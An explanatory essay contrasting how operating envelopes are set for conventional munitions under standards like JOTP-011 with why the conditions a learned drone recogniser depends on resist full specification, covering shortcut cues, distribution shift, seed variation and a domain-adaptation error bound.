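# Operating envelopes for machine-learning systems: why environmental conditions are harder to specify than for conventional weapons

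## What an operating envelope is and how it is set for a conventional weapon

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the people responsible for a system expect it to reach a stated level of performance. A temperature range alone is not an envelope because it leaves out the expected performance, which "safe to fire between -46 °C and 63 °C" includes. Engineers write envelopes for missiles, radios and batteries, where the conditions are mostly physical limits such as temperature, humidity and vibration.

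Machine-learning models fit this form badly. They learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, and their performance depends on how closely each new input resembles those examples. A list of physical limits cannot capture that resemblance. The conventional method is still the place to start because it works for conventional weapons, for reasons that mostly do not hold for a learned model.

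### From a list of stresses to a firing test

The main US military reference on the subject is MIL-STD-810, the Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, whose current edition is revision H with Change 1 (2022). It describes a process called tailoring, in which engineers work out the stresses that a particular item will meet and choose tests to match. The standard itself does not impose design or test specifications.

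The worked example here is the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Joint Ordnance Test Procedure (JOTP)-011* (2014), which covers missiles, rockets, torpedoes and sea mines launched from ships, submarines and land platforms. Separate procedures cover shoulder-launched munitions (*JOTP-010A*, 2014) and mortar cartridges (the Department of Defense's *JOTP-023*, 2020). The US services wrote JOTP-011 as an interim text until NATO approved an equivalent, AAS3P-11. The NATO text may since have replaced it, so anyone planning a test today would need to check first.

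Setting an operating envelope begins with naming the stresses. JOTP-011 lists about thirty in a one-page chart. Half are climatic, including humid heat, icing, salt fog, sand and dust, and mould growth. A dozen are mechanical, such as shaking during rail transport, a drop in the packaging and launch shock. The remaining three are electromagnetic: radiation, electrostatic discharge and lightning.

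Each stress then needs a limit, which depends on the climate and the expected life of the item. Planners draw up a life cycle environmental profile, which describes what the munition goes through in storage, transport, maintenance, training, firing and disposal. They use weather records to set the numbers. The lowest temperature in *JOTP-011*, -51 °C, comes from MIL-STD-810, where it is the low extreme for one of the climate categories that group regions by how hot or cold they get.

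The hot limit takes more work, because a munition lying in the sun gets hotter than the air around it. Testers expose an inert round with sensors inside it to a simulated solar day and record the highest temperature the propellant, warhead or fuze would reach. If nobody has made that measurement, the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command prescribes 71 °C.

Tailoring removes items from the list or makes them harsher. *AFGS-87219B*, a US Air Force guide specification for aircraft electrical power systems, warns against pointless requirements, such as solar radiation for equipment inside a closed bay. It also identifies the risk of misjudging the true environment as the weak point of the procedure. Under JOTP-011, planners must adjust the test levels if a munition's profile includes conditions well beyond the standard ones. A national safety authority must approve departures from the standard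 profiles before testing starts, and the reasons must be recorded.

The testers then age the samples by applying the stresses roughly in the order in which a munition would meet them. They apply some stresses together, such as vibration and temperature, because the order or the combination can create a hazard that no single stress would. The climatic part of *JOTP-011* includes ten 24-hour cycles of damp heat, and cold storage at -51 °C for land munitions or -46 °C for those at sea. It also includes five abrupt swings between 21 °C and -51 °C, which simulate the move from a warm store into an arctic night.

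*JOTP-011* requires cold samples to settle at -46 °C before firing, and hot samples to settle at 63 °C or the measured solar temperature of the unpackaged round, whichever is higher. If that solar temperature has not been measured, the hot samples must settle at 71 °C. A sample has settled when the temperature of its slowest-responding part is changing by no more than 2 °C per hour. The crew must then fire the round remotely within thirty minutes of its leaving the chamber, while high-speed cameras, radars or infrared sensors record the launch.

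A round passes if it launches without throwing out hazardous debris or detonating, separates safely from its tube, and flies and explodes where it adds no danger to the firing crew. Testers also record other aspects of its performance, but these count towards acceptance only where they affect safety. The two temperatures therefore define a safety envelope, and a buyer needs other tests to find out whether the missile hits its target at -46 °C.

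The last step is the margin, some distance between what the item can bear and what it will meet. For a pressure vessel, such as the casing of a rocket motor, engineers can calculate it:

margin = (bursting pressure ÷ highest expected pressure) − 1

A hypothetical casing that bursts at 30 megapascals and meets at most 20 in service has a margin of 50 per cent. Other margins have no formula. For example, most munitions would be inside their shipping container during a sudden change of temperature, but testers expose the bare round, which is harsher. Testers also look for near misses. *JOTP-011* explains that for every sample that fails, many more usually almost fail, and that when few samples are available, an X-ray that finds a crack is nearly as useful as a failure.

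The envelope remains provisional even after it is set. A munition's service life is a prediction that becomes less reliable the longer the munition stays outside controlled storage. The armed forces keep examining munitions in service and revise the prediction.

### Why so few tests are enough

Thirty stresses is a small number, and instruments can measure nearly all of them. Testers can therefore set a chamber to -46 °C, and a soldier with a thermometer can later check whether the weapon is inside its envelope.

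Engineers also understand, at least in outline, the physics of how a conventional weapon fails. Repeated cooling can crack the energetic material in a rocket motor, and a cracked charge can produce dangerous pressure when it burns. Engineers can therefore choose a test that checks for this cracking. *JOTP-011* includes one that puts two units through twenty daily cycles between 10 °C and -51 °C, with four hours at each extreme and eight hours for each transition.

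The assumption that saves the most effort is that performance usually gets worse towards the extremes. AFGS-87219B treats this as generally accepted for high and low temperature. Write f(x) for performance at temperature x, somewhere between a cold limit a and a hot limit b. If f rises to a single peak and then falls, every temperature in between satisfies

f(x) ≥ the smaller of f(a) and f(b)

so two tests, one at each end, vouch for the whole range. Nobody needs to fire at 5 °C, 6 °C and 7 °C. With several variables the range becomes a box, and the same reasoning holds for its corners, provided that performance has at most one peak along any straight line through the box. The number of corners does grow quickly. Thirty stresses with a low and a high setting each would give 2³⁰ of them, over a billion. Engineers escape this because they know which stresses interact: they combine those and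 apply the others one after another.

This assumption has exceptions. A bracket may resonate and break at an intermediate frequency yet survive higher and lower ones. But resonance is well understood, so engineers expect it and sweep through the frequencies to find it.

### A learned object recogniser

A small drone might carry a camera that points at the ground and a model that marks every vehicle in the picture. Nobody can write down what a vehicle looks like from every height and angle, so developers collect many aerial images and have people draw a box around each vehicle. Images marked this way are called labelled, meaning they come with the correct answer.

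Most of the images go into the training set. A training program runs the model on each one, compares the model's boxes with the ones people drew, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, to reduce the difference. The developers keep the remaining images out of training and use them as the test set. These give a fairer measure of performance because the model cannot have memorised them.

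Two figures usually describe the result. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported vehicles that are real. Suppose the test images contain 200 vehicles and the model reports 180, of which 160 are real. Recall is then 160/200, or 80 per cent, and precision is 160/180, or about 89 per cent. The model missed 40 vehicles, and in 20 reports it mistook something else, perhaps a shed or a shadow, for a vehicle.

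The model also attaches a confidence score to each report, usually a number between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold and discard the reports below it. A higher threshold tends to raise precision and lower recall. The score may not match the actual probability that a report is right. Of a hundred reports with a score of 0.9, for example, only seventy may turn out to be vehicles.

All these figures apply to one particular mixture of images, called a distribution. A distribution is how often each kind of input, and each correct answer, occurs in a dataset or in a place of use. If the test images come mostly from dry farmland in summer, a recall of 80 per cent applies to those conditions, and applying it to a town under snow requires further evidence. A difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in use is a distribution shift. There are several types, which affect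 the errors differently. A single image unlike those in the training set, such as the first one taken through thick smoke, is an out-of-distribution input.

An envelope for this recogniser might specify recall of at least 80 per cent and precision of at least 85 per cent, but the hard part is defining the conditions under which those figures hold.

### The hardware still has limits of its own

The drone also has a battery, a processor, motors and a radio link, and these have an envelope of the conventional kind. The drone does its job only where the conditions suit both the hardware and the model:

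envelope of the drone = envelope of the hardware ∩ envelope of the model

where ∩ means the conditions that the two have in common. Good recall is of no use on an aircraft that has had to land and cool down.

The US Army ran into this in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, during a ten-day exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6. The exercise brought together about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies and concepts, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The centrepiece was Next Generation Command and Control, a network that uses AI to help commanders plan and decide. Shortly before the exercise began, its director, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the site had already reached 106 °F (41 °C).

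The air temperature neared 43 °C during the exercise. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not charge, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* also reports trouble with lithium-ion batteries and gives a higher peak of 50.5 °C, citing the British newspaper *The Telegraph*.

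The evidence is firmer for other equipment than for the servers, because officers and soldiers described those failures directly to reporters. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that some Starlink satellite terminals used by troops overheated and passed less data until soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over the antennas. An infantry sergeant told the reporter for DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) that the Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if he flew it too long. Its maker, Anduril, acknowledged the problem and said it was working on procedures, software and cooling. The Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked by day and by night.

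None of this counts against the conventional method. JOTP-011 lists high temperature, and its testers fire the hot samples at 63 °C, well above 43 °C, although air temperature and the temperature inside a munition are not quite the same. The Army had chosen to buy commercial equipment first, which is cheaper, quicker to field and often less hardened against heat. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who runs the Army's command-network programmes, told Breaking Defense that officials already knew some of its limitations, and that he would rather try simple remedies than pay four times as much for special hardware. The Army did not treat the failures as decisive. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) records that on the last day the Army announced that the command network was ready to spread across the force.

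The Bolt-M shows that even a heat limit can require more than one number. Whether the drone overheats depends on the air, the sun and how long the operator keeps it hovering, so a useful envelope would have to include how people fly it. Anduril's representatives had given the soldiers a "cheat sheet" for overheating.

The exercise provides much less evidence about recognition models. The soldiers who spoke to DefenseScoop identified targets themselves, from ordinary or thermal video. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, another account of the *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that troops flew the drones for limited periods and without full use of their AI tools. Before a demonstration flight, a soldier had a colleague wipe the fine desert powder they call "moon dust" off a drone's lens. A camera behind a dusty lens can work perfectly and be within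 every limit in its specification, yet still produce pictures unlike any in a recogniser's training set.

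## Why the conditions a learned model depends on are hard to list

Dust on a lens is easy to add to a list of conditions once someone has noticed it. Knowing when the list is complete is harder, even when the list is of manageable length. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) builds on a catalogue of thirty factors that degrade camera images, about as many as the stresses in JOTP-011. But its procedure has to allow for experiments, because nobody knows beforehand how some of the factors will affect the model.

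Six claims support the argument that a list of the conditions a learned model depends on cannot be completed. A model's cues come from training rather than from its designers, many conditions have no agreed scale, errors need not grow steadily as conditions become more extreme, conditions interact, an operating envelope applies to only one trained version, and opponents change the conditions on purpose. Only the first is a difference in kind from conventional weapons. The other five problems also affect missiles and differ only in degree, though a learned model's unknown cues make most of them worse.

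### Training finds its own cues

Developers do not specify which features of an image a recogniser should use. Training can exploit any feature that helps to reproduce the boxes people drew. In aerial pictures, that could be the vehicle's outline, its shadow, the road under it or a faint pattern left by one type of sensor. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it works in the training data but has no lasting connection to the object. If a recogniser relies on roads, its operating envelope should include distance from a road, but the developers have no reason to list that condition because they never chose the cue.

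For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition methods on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), Shaya covered the vehicle in each image with a blank central square, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 99.1 per cent with whole images.

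This result alone proves only that the ground reveals which vehicle is in the image, since a network trained on whole images might ignore the ground. Shaya's next experiment suggests that such networks do use it. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, networks trained on whole images from two simple scenes got 22.8 per cent right in new, more cluttered scenes. Networks that saw only the vehicle got 30.8 per cent. Removing the background should not help if the networks were already ignoring it. Extra radar data did not solve the problem, as a network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images scored 4 to 6 points higher than the original one on background alone. The work is a single-author preprint, but Shaya traces the MSTAR finding back to studies from 2004 and 2005.

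Conventional weapons and sensors also depend on their surroundings. Early heat-seeking missiles could chase the sun or a decoy flare. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites reports that fog and light rain hampered visual and thermal cameras when drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours. But the designer of a heat seeker chose heat as the cue, and so knows to check the effects of the sun, flares and warm ground. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) states in passing that older autonomous weapons such as the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple.

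Researchers can also find a shortcut once the model exists. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) reports an audit that uses artificial images in which the researchers control each factor. On a standard set of simple shapes, the audit revealed that a model was using horizontal position as a shortcut. Further training on images aimed at the faults it found removed the shortcut and raised accuracy from 49.9 to 79.0 per cent. This kind of audit solves part of the problem, but it covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary, and an aerial photograph has far more of these than a picture of a square. The makers of a rocket motor also know before they build it that cold can crack the charge, whereas the makers of a recogniser learn what it depends on afterwards, and perhaps only in part.

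### Many conditions have no agreed scale

A limit needs a number, and a number needs a scale. No instrument reads out how urban or how cluttered a scene is.

*Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025), a study of object detection from drones, groups its results into numerical bands for altitude and camera angle, but describes weather only as cloudy, foggy, snowy or sunny. The study's own method did best in almost every condition but came second in fog. The paper's proposed explanation is that the images labelled "foggy" contained quite different amounts of fog. A drone operator who read "works in fog" on a data sheet would likewise not know how much fog the system could handle.

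The words used to describe conditions can also suggest an order of difficulty that does not exist. In *AirV2X* (2025), which compares detection methods that combine aerial and ground views, every method did better in urban scenes than in rural ones, though a planner might expect urban scenes to be harder. That may well be peculiar to the data, but it means that good results in urban scenes would not have shown that a method worked as well in rural ones.

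The missing scales can often be made. Meteorologists measure fog as visibility in metres, and Levy Birkental and colleagues added artificial fog to their images at ten levels, each defined by how strongly the air scatters light. Engineers had to agree on what counts as a severe dose of sand and dust before they could test for it, and environmental planners could do the same for many features of a scene. A scale for "cluttered" would take longer to make because the word covers how many objects there are, how close together they stand and how much they resemble the target.

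A scale that suits people may not suit a model. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cautions that equal nominal levels of degradation may affect different models differently. One way around this is to define the levels by their effect. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* does this for scratches on a lens, which it rates "high" when they impair object detection. This is convenient for planning tests, but it would be circular in an operating envelope, because it would mean only that the recogniser works unless the lens is too scratched for it to work. A mechanic inspecting the lens needs to know how many scratches are too many.

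### Errors need not grow steadily towards the extremes

Testing a missile at its coldest and hottest limits is enough to cover the temperatures in between only because performance has a single peak, so it is worst at one of the limits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly describes physical systems as changing mostly smoothly and slowly inside the envelope, with exceptions that engineers know, such as the sudden changes in an aircraft's behaviour near the speed of sound. With many learned models, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The limits of acceptable performance may then be scattered throughout the range instead of lying at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where.

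The guidebook reports no experiment on this point, but Shaya ran one. A radar's depression angle is how far below the horizon it points. Shaya trained networks only on images taken at 15° and 60°. The networks averaged 72.6 per cent accuracy on held-back images from those two angles, but only 57.9 per cent at 30° and 56.9 per cent at 45°. Someone who tested at both ends and followed the usual rule of assuming similar performance in between would have overestimated accuracy there by about fifteen percentage points.

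This dip occurred because the middle angles were furthest from any training image. For a learned model, an extreme condition is one far from the training data, and it can lie in the middle of a physical range. *VisMoDAl* (2025) reports a stranger case, in which a model that relates images to text was tested under increasing levels of simulated snow. Its performance dropped sharply at level 4 and partly recovered at level 5. This result comes from one model and one simulation of snow, so it shows that such reversals can happen but is little evidence of how common they are.

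Learned models often degrade steadily as conditions worsen. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares four detectors on everyday photographs and reports that, for most kinds of image corruption, detection performance fell steadily as severity rose. Levy Birkental and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the effect of fog on a detector that looks for drones in the sky. In such cases, performance at intermediate severities lies between the results at the two extremes, but that range may be too wide to be useful. The drone detector lost 96 per cent of its score in the thickest fog, so tests at the extremes would show only that the loss in lighter fog was between zero and 96 per cent. Most of the loss occurred in light to moderate fog, and a tester would need to measure several points within that narrow range to find a usable limit.

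A smooth average can also hide individual failures. Detection scores are calculated over thousands of images, so a system may miss some vehicles even at mild settings while its average score barely changes. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for failures between the planned test points. Conventional weapons can also have unexpected problems in the middle of their operating range, such as resonance, which testers can find with a frequency sweep. The difference is one of degree, but it is large in practice because nobody yet knows of an equivalent test for a recogniser.

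### Conditions interact

Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If snow alone cost the drone's recogniser 5 points of recall and low sun alone cost another 5, a planner might expect to lose 10 when they coincide:

interaction = loss(snow and low sun) − loss(snow) − loss(low sun)

In this hypothetical case, the actual loss might be 30 points, because long shadows on white ground look like vehicles. The interaction would then account for 20 of those points, and testing snow and sun separately would not reveal it.

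In simulations reported in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), stop-sign detection broke down when several kinds of extreme weather coincided with a tree that partly hid the sign. But a single case with every condition at its worst does not show whether the conditions interacted or their effects simply added up.

In Shaya's radar data, networks learned thirty types of vehicle at both 15° and 60°, and another ten at 15° only. A checklist that covered vehicle types and angles separately would have shown no gap, because the training set included every type and both angles. Only images of those ten types at 60° were missing. At 60°, the networks recognised the thirty types 68.6 per cent of the time and the other ten only 9.0 per cent. They misidentified 89.5 per cent of the images of the ten types as one of the thirty. Networks trained without any images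 at 60° did better on the ten types, recognising them 22.4 per cent of the time. Shaya's explanation is that the networks trained at both angles had learned to treat the look of a steep image as a cue for the thirty types seen at that angle.

Conditions also tend to occur together. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the examples of snow, which falls mainly in winter, when the sun is lower, and fog, which is more likely in the morning and evening than at midday. Testers therefore cannot use images from ordinary winter flights to separate the effect of snow from that of low sun. However, they can skip combinations that hardly ever occur.

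Missiles face interacting stresses too, and their testers manage by combining only the stresses that physics links. Software testers can also limit the combinations they try. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that combination testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors, so a well-chosen set of tests can cover every pair of factors without covering every combination. If that holds for a recogniser, interactions only add to the testing required. For a learned model, however, it remains an assumption, and *TestifAI* identifies predicting behaviour when many factors change together as the unsolved part.

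### An envelope belongs to one trained version

Developers retrain models to fix faults, but a fix in one condition can worsen performance in another. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second copy of their detector on a mixture of clear and foggy images. It did better at every level of fog, but its score under clear skies fell by 9.1 per cent. The fog was artificial and followed a fixed pattern, thickest near the centre of the picture, so the size of the gain and loss might differ outdoors. Still, retraining can make an existing envelope inaccurate. A user who kept the old envelope after this update would have been too pessimistic about fog and too optimistic about clear weather.

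Even without any intended change, a second round of training produces a different model. The order of the training images and some of the starting numbers are random, and both come from a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the resulting problem its name. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test. Write R_P(f) for the average error of model f on the distribution P from which the training and test images come. The procedure picks some model from the set

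{ f : R_P(f) is close to the lowest achievable }

and the test cannot distinguish between the members of this set. On another distribution Q, such as the same country in winter, their errors R_Q(f) may be far apart.

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The results of ten models for diagnosing eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the standard test.

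The fifty models failed in different ways. If the background had simply been the best cue in the training data, all of them should have learned it and failed alike. More than one cue therefore fit the training data, and chance determined which one each model learned.

Those classifiers are now old, but newer models show the same effect. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a modern speech recognition model six times with different random seeds. On speech like that in the training set, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied set of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on familiar speech did worst. Training on more data, from more varied recordings, reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on the error gaps between groups of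 speakers. These figures are for speech and do not apply to aerial imagery. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes from simulations that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

Developers can solve much of this problem simply by freezing the model and stating its version number in the envelope. A frozen model even has an advantage over a missile, because every copy has exactly the same parameters, while two production lots of propellant may differ slightly. Any product needs retesting after a change, but the problem is worse for learned models because developers update them so often, and because an unchanged score on the standard test is weak evidence that the envelope is unchanged.

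### An opponent changes the conditions on purpose

Unlike the weather, an opponent can deliberately exploit a system's weak spots. Crews can hide vehicles under netting, park them in unusual places or jam the drone's radio. Tests on last year's images may be a poor guide to how the system will handle such tactics, since the opponent is trying to make the next images different.

The US military encountered some of this difficulty in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, spent four days near Fort Wainwright in Alaska testing two long-range attack drones meant to find and hit targets despite jamming. Neither performed well under jamming, according to Defense News, which sent a reporter. On the second day, a drone made by the company AV repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. One made by Dragoon flew past its target, hit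 the ground and burned.

These trials support only limited conclusions. Trent Emeneker, who leads the project, told Defense News that it was too early for a diagnosis and mentioned the interplay of jamming and software bugs. The cause may have been the navigation, an ordinary programming error or a learned component. By the end of the trials, both drones had also made impacts and were coming closer to their targets. Still, the trials show that a deliberate disturbance can defeat a system built to withstand it.

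Opponents have long used flares and radar jamming against conventional weapons, but testers can at least set the power and frequency of jamming. With a recogniser, an opponent can also exploit cues that the system's own developers have not identified. If the drone's model depends on shadows, an opponent who discovers this by trial and error can exploit it with a few sheets of cloth, even in perfect weather. One of the most severe failures in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* involved a deliberately altered stop sign under clear skies, which an envelope that listed only weather would have counted as favourable conditions.

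### What a demand for full specification asks for

Engineers usually use learned models because they cannot fully specify the operational domain, according to Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which studies cameras that find the runway for a landing aircraft. A military buyer's demand that the developer specify the conditions completely or not sell the system would therefore, taken literally, rule out learned models for the tasks that lead people to use them.

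The demand combines two different things, a description of the task and a description of the circumstances of use. Describing the task means stating everything that makes a patch of pixels a vehicle. If anyone could do that, a programmer could turn the description into rules and the drone would not need a learned model. Much of the description of circumstances can be written. Dario and colleagues accept that engineers can set limits on a system's position, speed and weather, but they caution that these limits do not always match the boundaries that matter in the images. A drone may fly at the permitted height at noon on a clear day and still pass over a field of solar panels unlike anything in its training set.

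Mathematical proof does not remove the need to list these conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) presents a method for analysing the safety of a system that relies on a learned model. The method assumes that an expert can name a finite set of environmental conditions and supply data for each, and its results apply only to those conditions.

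Armies have always relied on human observers without a written envelope, so the lack of a complete list does not in itself disqualify a model. But commanders have long experience of what people fail to see at dusk, in fog or after a night without sleep, and an observer can usually say that the view is poor. This experience is much less useful for predicting when a model will fail. D'Amour and colleagues note that image models often fail under changes that people do not find difficult, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of sharp declines in performance caused by variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Commanders therefore need a written envelope more for a model than for an observer, even though it is harder to write.

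A buyer can reasonably ask for a partial specification that includes limits on measurable conditions, test results from within those limits, a description of the training data, and the model version they all apply to. The buyer would still have to accept that the specification leaves out some conditions that matter. If one of those conditions could lead to an unacceptable mistake, the buyer could consistently refuse the system for that use.

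## How a change of place, season or sensor changes the error rate

The test results in such a partial specification apply only to the mixture of images the testers used, and the mixture in actual use can be different even if every condition stays within its stated limits.

Some notation helps to show what such a change does to the error rate. Let x be a candidate object, a patch of the picture that might show a target, and let y be the correct answer, "target" or "not a target". The joint distribution p(x, y) is how often each pair occurs in a given place. The error rate of a model f there is

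R_p(f) = Σ p(x, y) · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model enters only through the bracket and the place only through p, so even a frozen model has a different error rate for each p. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses essentially the same sum to define the failure probability of a learned component, with an aircraft camera that looks for no-entry signs as the example. Pai calls a careful description of how often each input occurs a key requirement when engineers define the operational design domain, aviation's name for an operating envelope.

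### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution can be split in two equivalent ways, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the chance that a given image shows a target, and p(x|y) describes what targets, or non-targets, look like. Changing one factor and holding its partner fixed gives three kinds of shift. With p for the place of testing and q for the place of use, they are:

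- covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x)
- label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y)
- concept shift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), while q(x) = p(x)

Snow cover is a covariate shift. A truck in snow is still a truck, but images that were rare in the test are now common. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives other causes that mostly work in this way, including slow changes in the landscape, dirt on a sensor and even an update to the sensor's software. The model's chance of error on any particular image, e(x), stays the same, and only the weights change:

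R_q(f) = Σ q(x) · e(x)

A tester can therefore use reweighting to recalculate the error rate for a snowier place, but only if the tester has some snow images from which to measure e(x) for snow.

Label shift occurs when the drone moves from a front line, where many vehicles are military, to a town where almost all are civilian. If each kind of vehicle looks as it did before, recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-targets that the model reports as targets) stay the same. Precision changes because it also depends on the proportion of vehicles that are targets.

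In a concept shift, the right answer changes for the same image. Suppose a model marks a certain type of truck as hostile, and friendly forces capture a third of these trucks. The model is now wrong about that third, and a better camera would not help. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can occur when classes are defined relative to some frame of reference, as "hostile" is. Developers can avoid this case by having the model report only the type of vehicle and using other sources to determine its ownership.

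A new sensor can cause more than one kind of shift. A change in how it records colours is a covariate shift. But if the new lens magnifies more, a shape 20 pixels long that used to be a lorry may now be a car, so the correct label for the same image patch has changed too.

The images do not always show which shift has occurred. Suppose the drone sends back twice as many patches that show a long grey rectangle. There may be more lorries (label shift), or more ambiguous rectangles of which the same proportion are lorries (covariate shift). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish the two. Someone therefore has to find out what the rectangles are. Both shifts can also occur together, as when the drone moves to a town in winter, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) shows how to treat such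 cases as one shift followed by the other.

### A different mix of conditions

Suppose the recogniser is right about 98 per cent of candidate objects in desert and 68 per cent in snow. If s is the share of candidates seen in snow, its overall accuracy in per cent is

accuracy = 98 · (1 − s) + 68 · s = 98 − 30s

If a model is 98 per cent accurate in desert and 68 per cent accurate in snow, its accuracy on a test set that is 90 per cent desert and 10 per cent snow is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 per cent. In a deployment that is 20 per cent desert and 80 per cent snow, its accuracy is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 68 = 74 per cent. The error rate rises from 5 to 26 per cent, although the model is unchanged and an envelope specified as "desert and snow" would cover both cases. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this a sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same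 but their proportions change.

By the same formula, a buyer who needs 90 per cent accuracy can accept snow in up to about 27 per cent of cases.

The 74 per cent estimate for the deployment is much less certain than the 95 per cent test result. If the test set had 1,000 candidates, only 100 were in snow, and those 100 carry 80 per cent of the weight in the deployment estimate, compared with 10 per cent in the test result. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the margin of error is about 1 point either way for the test result and about 7 points for the deployment estimate. "Snow" is also as vague a label as "foggy", so the 68 per cent figure may not hold in deeper snow than the test images showed.

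### Fewer targets

Now suppose that recall is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. With π as the share of candidate objects that are targets,

precision = 0.90π ÷ (0.90π + 0.02(1 − π))

The table works this out for 10,000 candidates.

| | 10% are targets | 0.5% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 50 |
| Targets found | 900 | 45 |
| False alarms | 180 | 199 |
| Precision | 83% | 18% |
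| All errors | 280 | 204 |

When targets are rare, more than four in five reports are false. But the drone makes fewer errors in total, so its overall accuracy rises from 97.2 to 98.0 per cent, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy would think it had improved.

To restore 83 per cent precision, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. They could raise the confidence threshold, but that would usually reduce recall.

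The confidence scores also become misleading. Suppose that 10 per cent of candidates in the test were targets, and 90 per cent of the reports with a score of 0.9 were right. If only 0.5 per cent of candidates are targets in the new conditions, then by Bayes' rule about 29 per cent of the reports with that score will be right. An operator who knows the new frequency can make this correction, provided the scores were accurate in the test.

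All of this assumes a pure label shift, in which the civilian vehicles look like those in the test. A town may have buses and cranes that the test set lacked, which would change the false-alarm rate as well.

### What can be guaranteed without new labels

Both calculations used measured error rates for the new conditions. Often nobody has labelled images from the place where the drone is going. The classical result on what the old error rate still guarantees comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that chooses between two answers,

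error in new place ≤ error in old place + ½d + λ

Both extra terms refer to H, the set of all models that the training procedure could have produced. The distance d is based on how often two models in H disagree with each other. The largest difference between the old place and the new one in that disagreement rate, for any pair of models, is ½d. The term λ is the sum of the error rates in the two places for h\*, the model in H for which that sum is lowest.

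The proof takes three steps. First, if h is wrong about an image from the new place, then either h\* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so h's error rate there is at most h\*'s error rate plus their rate of disagreement. Second, by the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the new place than in the old one. Third, the models can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in the old place is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

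The distance measures changes in the images, and λ accounts for changes in the correct answers. If a third of all images showed trucks that were then captured and used by the other side, any model that classified those trucks correctly before would be wrong about them afterwards, so λ would be at least a third.

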